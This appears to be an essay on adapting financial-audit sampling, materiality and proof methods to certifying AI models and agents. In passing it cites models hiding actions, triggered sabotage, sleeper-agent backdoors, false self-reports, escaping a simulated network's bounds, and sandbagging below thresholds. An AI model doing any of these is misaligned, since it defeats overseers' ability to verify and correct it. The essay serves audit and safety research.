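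An auditor with full access has a complete list of a model's weights, but a single weight isn't right or wrong the way an invoice is. Features are easier to judge, but the lists of them are incomplete. Templeton and colleagues' search for London boroughs worked much like the check against a shipping log, because it started from places that Claude 3 Sonnet could name. An auditor can run this kind of check only for concepts they think to look up.

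The GAO says auditors can't use monetary-unit sampling if they don't know the amounts of individual items. A component of a neural network has no dollar amount, and each obvious substitute measure of its size has a serious problem.

| Substitute for size | How the auditor would measure it | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | The component's share of the variation in activations | A component with a tiny share may still control a dangerous behaviour |
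| Causal influence | The change in the model's output when the auditor removes the component | The result depends on the texts used, and separate effects may not add up |
| Potential harm | The worst outcome the component could cause | The auditor would have to know what the component can do, which is what the audit is meant to find out |

Causal influence looks like the most promising measure of size because it measures what a component does to the output, but it can miss components that duplicate each other's effect. Suppose either of two components is enough to produce a harmful answer. Removing only one doesn't change the answer, so both appear to have a size of zero, and sampling in proportion to size would never select them, even though removing both would prevent the answer.

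An unexplained component of a model is more like a debt in a company's accounts than an invoice, because the possible error has no cap. An invoice recorded at $1,000 can't be overstated by more than $1,000, since its true value can't be less than zero, but a company that records a debt of $1,000 might really owe $1 million. The GAO generally recommends a different sampling method when auditors expect understatements larger than the recorded amount.

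For instance, suppose a component accounts for 0.001% of the variance and makes the model sabotage its work when a rare trigger appears. If the auditor draws 60 components in proportion to their variance, the chance of selecting this one is about 0.06%. If none of the 60 is harmful, the auditor could correctly conclude that harmful components account for less than 5% of the variance, but this would put no limit on the harm they could do.

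If no component could cause more than *K* units of harm per unit of size, and the total size were *S*, a clean sample would let the auditor put an upper bound of 0.05 × *K* × *S* on the harm. For overstated invoices, *K* is 1. For a model, the auditor would need an argument for some finite *K*, which more sampling can't provide.

### Items the auditor cannot read

Monetary-unit sampling also assumes that the auditor will recognise an error on seeing it. The PCAOB treats the risk of missing such an error as part of nonsampling risk, and says good planning and supervision can make it negligible. That is reasonable for invoices, but much less so for a model's features, whose labels can score well in automated tests and still be wrong.

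If auditors can't examine an item, perhaps because the paperwork is missing, and no alternative check is possible, the GAO tells them to count it as an error. Suppose an interpretability tool explains 70% of the variance and, for the sake of argument, an auditor could sample variance like dollars. About 18 of 60 draws would land in the unexplained part and count as errors. With a 5% tolerance, the model would fail by a wide margin.

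A tool that explained 99.9% of the variance would give a clean sample 94% of the time, but it could still be missing hundreds of thousands of rare features.

### Errors that matter at any size

Financial auditors judge errors by more than their size. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), by the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, considers a company whose managers and auditor call a 4% overstatement of net income immaterial because it is under 5%. The staff accept a 5% rule of thumb as a first step but not as a complete test. A small error may be material if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit, increases managers' bonuses or conceals an unlawful transaction.

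The staff also warn against assuming that small deliberate errors are immaterial. Intent can be strong evidence that an error is material, because managers who falsify a figure presumably expect investors to care about it, but it doesn't automatically make the error material. Investors would probably also want to know if managers routinely misstated earnings by just under the threshold.

Similar reasoning applies to AI models. If a model deletes a file by mistake in one of 3,000 tests, the auditor can treat this as a failure rate. If it deletes the file to hide what it has done, the auditor has reason to doubt all the other tests, because the model may have hidden other things without being caught. A developer who trained a model until it scored just below a capability threshold would also deserve more scrutiny than one whose model happened to score there.

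Financial auditing has no reliable way to find errors that are material only because of their nature. The IAASB accepts that auditors can't practicably design procedures to detect them. The FRC, Britain's audit regulator, says in a later version of the standard that auditors can't detect all of them. The hazards that most worry AI auditors are often of this kind, so financial auditors' success with ordinary errors is little reason to expect the same method to find these hazards.

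### Sampling an agent's actions

The method works much better for an AI agent's actions, provided that software outside the agent records every action and limits its cost. The auditor can then use that limit as the action's size. The table illustrates this with invented figures for one month.

| Action | Number | Maximum loss from each | Total stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund to a customer | 50,000 | $100 | $5 million |
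| Payment to a supplier | 1,500 | $2,000 | $3 million |
| Change to a contract | 20 | $100,000 | $2 million |
| Total | 51,520 | | $10 million |

If the company can tolerate a loss of $500,000, the calculation is the same as for the invoices. The auditor picks 60 dollars at random from the total at stake and reviews the action each dollar belongs to. On average, 30 of the draws will be refunds, 18 will be supplier payments and 12 will be contract changes. If all the reviewed actions are harmless, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the agent caused less than $500,000 in losses that month.

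Suppose the agent had made five contract changes that each lost the full $100,000. Sampling by stake would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, while a sample of 60 actions chosen with equal probability would have only about a 0.6% chance. An auditor sampling with equal probability would have to review about 23,000 actions to reach 95%.

The auditor could also review all 20 contract changes and sample only the rest. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine an item individually if they aren't willing to accept sampling risk for it, which may be the case when that item alone could exceed the tolerable misstatement. If the contract changes caused no losses, 48 draws from the remaining $8 million of stake would be enough for the same tolerance.

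The premises are much easier to defend here than for a model's internals, but each can still fail:

- **The record may be incomplete.** The agent must not be able to edit the log or act outside it.
- **The stake may be wrong.** A refund that reveals a customer's bank details can cost far more than $100.
- **The cap may not hold.** An agent that can change its own permissions has no fixed cap, and several permitted actions may do more harm together than the sum of their caps.
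- **The reviewer may miss the harm.** An agent's account of its own actions can be false, as in Khurdi's experiments, so reviewers have to check what actually happened.

The cap on the stakes failed in the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity exercise. An auditor who assumed that Mythos 5 could affect only the simulated network would have rated the stakes of its actions as almost zero.

Even if all the premises hold, the result covers only a month that has already ended, much as a financial audit covers a past year. Applying it to the next month requires the transport assumption. The agent may also get new permissions, which would change the stakes.

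### How AI auditors set thresholds now

Current proposals for AI audits usually separate standards for the strength of evidence from thresholds for danger. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for the strength of evidence.

| Level | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of existing practice, recommended as a starting point for frontier AI generally |
| AAL-2 | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers, with more access to non-public information and less reliance on company statements |
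| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible, technically or organisationally |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible; auditors could rule out "materially significant deception" by the company |

Auditors take less on trust at each higher level. This resembles lowering detection risk in a financial audit, but it doesn't settle how much danger is acceptable. An AAL-4 audit could establish very reliably that a company's models were unsafe. The levels also apply the financial-audit concept of materiality to deception by the company. Ruling out deception by the model would be a separate task, because an honest company might not know that its model was hiding something.

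Developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) reports that recent models crossed thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which led developers to strengthen their protections. Capability thresholds such as Anthropic's CB-2 work like materiality, because they mark the point at which a finding changes a decision.

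These thresholds would be more useful with an equivalent of performance materiality. If a company has to act when a model's true score reaches 50, and its tests may understate that score by up to 10 points, it should act when the measured score reaches 40. The proposal to commit in advance to warning margins below the biology thresholds would have a similar effect.

Once a model crosses a capability threshold, the audit depends more on safeguards. Gomez and colleagues note that safety classifiers miss some harmful requests, which could leave a material risk at scale. If a classifier misses one in 1,000, a million harmful requests would produce about 1,000 misses. Whether that is tolerable depends on the harm each miss could cause. A thousand misses may be tolerable if they produce only rude jokes, but even one could do enormous harm if it produces a usable protocol for a pathogen.

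Gomez and colleagues also expect evidence from testing the model to go out of date faster than evidence about access controls, monitoring or governance, because new jailbreaks and prompting methods keep appearing. They suggest combining all of this evidence in an internal audit. In the audit risk model, this means gathering evidence about control risk as well as detection risk.

### Whether to set a tolerance for catastrophic harm

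People who favour an explicit tolerance can argue that every release implies one. METR did not consider the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 negligible, and the model was already in public use. If Anthropic had stated its tolerance as a number, critics could have compared it with risks society accepts elsewhere, such as aviation's limit on catastrophic software failures. Leaving the number unstated doesn't remove the risk and may make careless decisions harder to spot.

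*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives two reasons to distrust such numbers. First, engineers developed failure rates for hardware, whose parts wear out or break at random, while software fails because of design flaws. Second, general-purpose models have no defined operating conditions, so their possible uses, and therefore their risks, are too numerous to assess. Khlaaf doesn't reject all estimates of likelihood, and in one example rates biased output from a language model as "critical" in severity and "occasional" in likelihood, a band from one in 1,000 to one in ten. But Khlaaf wants assessors to specify a system's operating conditions before they rate its risks.

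The objection about hardware is weaker than it looks, because a program that always fails on the same inputs still has a well-defined failure rate if the auditor draws inputs at random from a stated population. Nobody can say which population to draw from without knowing the operating conditions, so the objection about those conditions is much stronger.

Consent is also a problem. The IAASB assumes that people who rely on accounts know that auditors work to a level of materiality, and an investor who dislikes the risk can usually sell the shares. People killed in an engineered pandemic may never have used an AI model or read an audit. A company therefore has a weak claim to set the tolerance for catastrophic harm by itself, and a government or other public body would have a better one.

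Whoever sets the threshold would also have to allow for risks that add up, as auditors do for errors when they set performance materiality. If ten developers each accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within ten years would be about 10%.

An explicit limit on total risk seems better than leaving the limit to each company's judgement, as long as nobody mistakes the limit for evidence that a model meets it. Sampling can supply that evidence only where something caps the harm. The PCAOB says that if the possible consequences of a wrong conclusion don't justify accepting some uncertainty, the only alternative is to examine everything. Nobody can yet examine everything inside a frontier model, but a company can cap the harm by withholding the permissions that could lead to a catastrophe, or by requiring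 a person to approve every action that uses them.

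## Bounding what the unexplained part can do

An auditor who samples a model's components can bound the harm they could do together only if the auditor can also bound the harm from each one. One way to look for such a bound is to replace everything unexplained with something neutral and work out how much the model's behaviour could change.

### The replacement inequality

Let *M* be the model and *M′* a copy in which the auditor has replaced the opaque part. Both get the same random prompt and use the same random numbers to pick their tokens, so that they don't give different answers just by chance. If *M* does harm, then either *M′* does harm too or the two differ. Therefore

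P(*M* does harm) ≤ P(*M′* does harm) + P(*M* and *M′* differ on harm).

The right-hand side adds the copy's harm rate to the disagreement rate. The table shows invented results for 100,000 uses.

| | *M′* does harm | *M′* does no harm |
|---|---|---|
| *M* does harm | 20 | 30 |
| *M* does no harm | 10 | 99,940 |

The model does harm in 50 uses. The copy does harm in 30 and the two disagree in 40, so the inequality gives a limit of 30 + 40 = 70. This limit is valid but 20 too high, because it counts twice the ten uses in which only the copy does harm.

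Because the auditor can explain everything left in *M′*, they might be able to show by reasoning that it is safe. If *M′* were also as capable as *M*, the developer could release *M′* instead, and disagreements between the two wouldn't matter. Current copies are less capable than the originals. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tested a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder that reads several layers at once, on a small model that writes children's stories. The copies scored above 0.9 for the first layer but only 0.13 for the last, on a scale where 1 means the copy predicts text as well as the original and 0 means it does no better than with the features at that layer set to zero.

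### How to replace the opaque part

Ablation is the removal or replacement of a component. Mean ablation replaces the component's activation with its average over many texts. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's activation on another text, chosen at random.

Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, uses resampling to test a whole explanation. The explanation has to specify which differences between texts matter to each component. If a component is supposed to track only whether the subject is plural, the researchers can swap in its value from any other text with a plural subject. They make all such swaps together and check whether the model still performs as well.

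Ablation can make a component look more important than it is. The average of the weekday circle is its centre, which represents no day, so mean ablation may give later layers an input they have never received. The model might then fail even if it could do the task without information about the day. Resampling uses values that do occur, but it can combine values that never occur together.

Removing a component can also make it look less important than it is, as when two components duplicate each other's effect and the auditor removes only one. If the opaque part improves half the answers and spoils the other half, removing it may change every answer but leave the average score the same. The replacement inequality therefore needs a count of disagreements on individual prompts.

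Rare triggers are the most serious problem for a claim that a model lacks a concept or capability. If no text in the test set contains the trigger, the component that responds to it will look unimportant under every kind of ablation. A large change after ablation is therefore a reason to investigate a component, but ablation can't show that a component is unimportant on texts outside the test set.

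### Why sampling both terms gains nothing

Suppose the auditor runs 3,000 random prompts through both *M* and *M′*, and they never differ on harm. By the zero-failure bound, their disagreement rate is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence. To limit *M*'s harm rate using the replacement inequality, the auditor has to add the copy's harm rate to that figure. If the copy was harmless in all 3,000 runs, the result is a limit of 0.2%. But *M* was then harmless in all 3,000 runs too, so testing *M* alone would have given a limit of 0.1% with about half the compute.

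Even a proof that the copy never does harm would only bring the limit back down to 0.1%. It would help with grading, though, because whenever *M* and *M′* write identical text, the auditor would know the text is harmless without judging it. With a proof that the two never disagree, the auditor would still have to sample the copy, which helps only if the copy takes much less compute to run.

Reading the model can therefore improve on these limits only if it bounds the copy's harm rate without sampling, or bounds the disagreement rate on unsampled inputs. An auditor who wants a total far below what the samples can support will usually need both, because the total is the sum of the two bounds and can't be smaller than either. If both bounds held for every possible input, they would also hold after release, whatever prompts people used.

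### Compact proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) tries to obtain such bounds for very small models. It describes a proof as a worst-case ablation, in which the unexplained parts take whatever values make the model perform worst. If the model still answers correctly with those values, it will answer correctly with any others the unexplained parts could take.

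Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with about 8,300 parameters, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models do this by giving larger numbers more attention, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1, and copying the number that gets the most. Testing all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs is feasible and proves a model's accuracy, but the proof is long and requires no understanding of the model. They used their explanation of how the models work to find shorter proofs.

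Because of a mathematical property of these models, the auditor can check a sequence by checking a list of simpler ones, each with the same largest and last numbers as the original and at most three different numbers. If the model is right on all the simpler sequences, it must be right on the original. Other shortcuts approximate parts of the calculation and assume the worst-case error. The table gives the average results.

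| Proof | Operations needed | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Test every sequence | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Test only the simpler sequences | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoid testing every combination of three numbers | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Use the cheapest approximations as well | about 2 million | 28.3% |

The proof from simpler sequences takes about four million times less computation than testing every sequence, but its upper bound on the error rate is 4.7%, when the true rate is 0.08%. A random sample of 3,000 sequences would typically contain two or three errors and give an upper bound between 0.2% and 0.3%. Unlike the proof's bound, the sample's has a 5% chance of being wrong, but a bound of 4.7% would be far too loose for any dangerous behaviour.

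Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, came closer to the replacement inequality. Their main networks have one hidden layer and combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. The proof has three steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised copy of the network.
2. For each input, calculate by how much the copy's score for the right answer exceeds its score for any wrong one.
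3. Limit how far the real network's scores can be from the copy's.

If the difference between the networks is too small to overturn the copy's lead, the real network must also be right. The calculation took a third as long as testing every input, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. Two explanations that other researchers had published for the same kind of network gave no useful bound on their own, so an explanation can evidently seem convincing and still leave out most of what a proof needs.

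*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the block of neurons that follows attention in a transformer. The models it studied add two numbers modulo 59, so 58 + 3 gives 2. Each neuron in the MLP computes the area of a rectangle under a curve, and together the rectangles approximate an integral whose exact value is known. Yip and colleagues could therefore bound the MLP's error on all inputs by checking the widths and positions of the rectangles, without running the model on those inputs. They counted a bound as meaningful if it showed that the error was smaller than the size of the correct value. That threshold is enough to support the explanation but much too lenient for a certificate.

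### Why unexplained noise loosens a proof

In the models that find the largest number, almost all of the attention calculation follows one simple pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next one. The calculation is a product of several matrices, and simplifying that product introduces little error. But a proof that takes less computation would simplify each matrix before multiplying them, which introduces a small error each time. When Gross and colleagues assumed that these errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof no longer guaranteed anything useful.

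Depth makes this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* uses a recursive bound for models with many layers:

error after a layer ≤ *K* × (error before it) + (new error from the explanation of that layer),

where *K* is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If *K* is 2 and each explanation adds an error of 0.01, the limit after 30 layers is over 10 million. The real error might stay near 0.01, because most differences don't point in the direction that the layer magnifies most. But the auditor can't use that fact in a proof without showing why it holds.

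For the 33-million-parameter story-writing model, the bound was meaningful within a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. The bound is loose partly because of the explanation, not the model. It treats one feature as dominant at each neuron and counts the others as error, but in an ordinary crosscoder the dominant feature made up only 30% of the total feature strength. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports that training the crosscoder to concentrate on one feature raised this share to 80%, while its error in reconstructing the activations rose by only 20%.

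The measure of interaction between features may also be a useful warning signal. In early experiments, it was significant in sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when given a trigger.

Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why noise doesn't build up from layer to layer, in which case better interpretability tools won't remove the problem. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with arguments about what typically happens.

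### Estimating behaviour from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, develops arguments of this kind, which it has called heuristic arguments. Someone making a heuristic argument assumes that quantities are unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. Suppose 100 errors each add or subtract 1. A proof has to allow for a total of 100, but if the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, the total will typically be around 10.

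Heuristic estimation differs from sampling. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates this by estimating what fraction of the numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. If 520 of 1,000 randomly chosen numbers do, the sampling estimate is 52%. A heuristic estimate starts from the presumption that the unchecked numbers split evenly and are unrelated to the checked ones, so it moves only from 50% to about 50.000002%.

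If a model behaves well only in tests, an auditor may need an estimate that does not generalise from the checked numbers. ARC wants its estimators never to assume that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour. The estimate is then only as good as the presumption of independence, and ARC accepts in the same post that such an estimator "could have terrible performance".

According to the Alignment Research Center's 2025 *Competing with sampling*, an explanation can be as large and as incomprehensible to people as the network itself, as long as an algorithm can use it to estimate the network's behaviour. In the most general case, the aim is to match the accuracy of sampling with the same amount of computing.

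The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has managed this for some extremely small trained networks. Its *AlgZoo* describes a network with ten parameters that identifies the second-largest number in a list of two. The network's weights divide all possible pairs into six regions. The network is always right in four of them, and in the other two it compares the numbers using weights that should be equal but differ by about one part in 2¹¹. From this, the researchers calculated an error rate of one in 2π × 2¹¹, or about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating it as accurately by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

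Counting regions quickly becomes impractical, because their number grows exponentially with depth. The largest of these networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks it more or less understands has 32 parameters. In a network with 432 parameters, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers, ARC found neurons that keep track of the largest number so far. But most of the network's 16 neurons have too many connections to analyse this way. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on this network.

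Random networks have proved easier. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start with inputs drawn from a bell curve and calculate how each layer changes their distribution. They track the averages, the correlations between neurons and some of the ways the activations depart from a bell curve. This lets them estimate the average output at the last layer without running the network on any inputs.

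They prove that their method is faster than sampling by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of neurons per layer. The proof covers random networks of a fixed depth with certain activation functions, and it requires a sufficiently strict accuracy target. In experiments with 256 neurons per layer, the method was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current software often takes longer to run than sampling.

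The results for rare events matter most to an auditor. The method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%, using about as much compute as drawing 5,695 samples. Those samples alone would almost always contain no such event.

These are estimates, not upper limits. The accuracy is an average over random networks, so it isn't guaranteed for any particular network, and training is likely to create the kind of relationship between neurons that the method ignores. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* proposes giving the estimator extra advice about these relationships and updating it at each step of training, but describes this as likely to be much harder than the work on random networks. ARC has also run a public contest on random networks. Its second phase, which closed in October, used networks 16 layers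 deep and 1,024 neurons wide, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

Heuristic estimation is a long way from working on frontier models. *Returning to ARC*, a post by the organisation's returning executive director, says that nobody can predict from GPT-5.6's internal workings how often it will solve simple, randomly generated maths problems. The post puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives at about 10%. An auditor today could use a heuristic estimate as a reason to look harder at some behaviour, but not as the error rate in a certificate.

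### Formal verification

Formal verification uses software to prove that a network has a stated property for every input in some region. One approach tracks the range of values each neuron could take. This is fast but tends to overestimate the ranges. Suppose *x* lies between −1 and 1, and two neurons both compute max(0, *x*). Their outputs are always equal, so the difference between them is always zero. But this approach records only that each output lies between 0 and 1, not that both depend on the same input, so it can prove only that the difference lies between −1 and 1.

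An exact verifier instead treats each neuron's on and off cases separately. With 300 neurons there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, though algorithms can rule out most of them without checking each one. In 2017, a verifier called Reluplex proved properties of prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons and five inputs. Newer verifiers can handle image classifiers with millions of parameters, but usually only to prove a much narrower claim, such as that no tiny change to one particular photograph will change its label. Gross and colleagues note that most work on verifying neural networks has concerned such local claims.

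A verifier that finishes gives a proof or, in many cases, an input that violates the property. A verifier that uses approximate ranges may also return an inconclusive result, in which case the auditor should withhold the certificate.

Besides size, another obstacle is defining the property to be proved. The collision-avoidance networks have five numerical inputs with physical meanings, so engineers can specify what the networks should do when another aircraft is far away. Nobody can write a formula that picks out every text that would help someone make a pathogen. An auditor could use a harm classifier as the definition, but the proof would then cover only what the classifier labels as harmful.

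### What the impossibility theorems imply

Some general theorems in computer science seem to rule out certification altogether. The best known is Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether what it computes has a given property, unless the answer is the same for all programs. To see why, we can take any program *Q* and write a new one that runs *Q* and then does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when *Q* finishes. An algorithm that could always detect harm could therefore determine whether any program will finish, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

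Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a fixed network with a limit on the length of its input and output. Such a network always finishes and has a finite number of possible inputs, so an auditor could in principle run them all and compute the exact probability of every answer. In practice there are too many inputs to run, about 10⁴⁷⁰ for prompts of only 100 tokens. The theorem becomes relevant again if a model can write programs and run them for an unlimited time, but not if their running time and memory are limited.

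A result about efficiency is more relevant. Deciding whether any input makes a network of simple neurons produce a given output is NP-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. The reason is that small networks can represent logical formulas. If *a*, *b* and *c* are each 0 or 1, then

1 − max(0, 1 − *a* − *b* − *c*)

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Another neuron can check that *m* such conditions all hold by computing max(0, sum − (*m* − 1)), and replacing *a* with 1 − *a* expresses "not *a*". If an output of 1 counts as harm, asking whether any input causes harm is the same as asking whether the formula can be true, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

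Therefore, no method can answer this question quickly for every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This difficulty applies to worst-case claims, not average-case ones. A formula with 100 variables and exactly one solution can pose much the same problem for the auditor as the secret trigger of 128 random bits, even though the auditor can see the whole network.

A particular network may still be easy to verify, because NP-hardness describes how the difficulty of the worst cases grows with size. Software often solves formulas with millions of variables because they have a helpful structure. The auditor has only one network to certify, and a developer could train it to be easy to analyse.

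Computational hardness adds to the asymmetry between presence and absence. A harmful input is a short proof of presence. But most computer scientists think that some true claims of absence have no short proof, although the claim for a given model may well have one.

A developer could also deliberately make a network hard to analyse, as with undetectable backdoors. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts that analysing a model's finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case if someone had obfuscated them with the strongest methods that cryptographers think possible. ARC plans to monitor all of training and record each piece of structure as it forms. An auditor would then need access to the training process as well as the finished model. ARC also does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of using that structure to improve an estimate.
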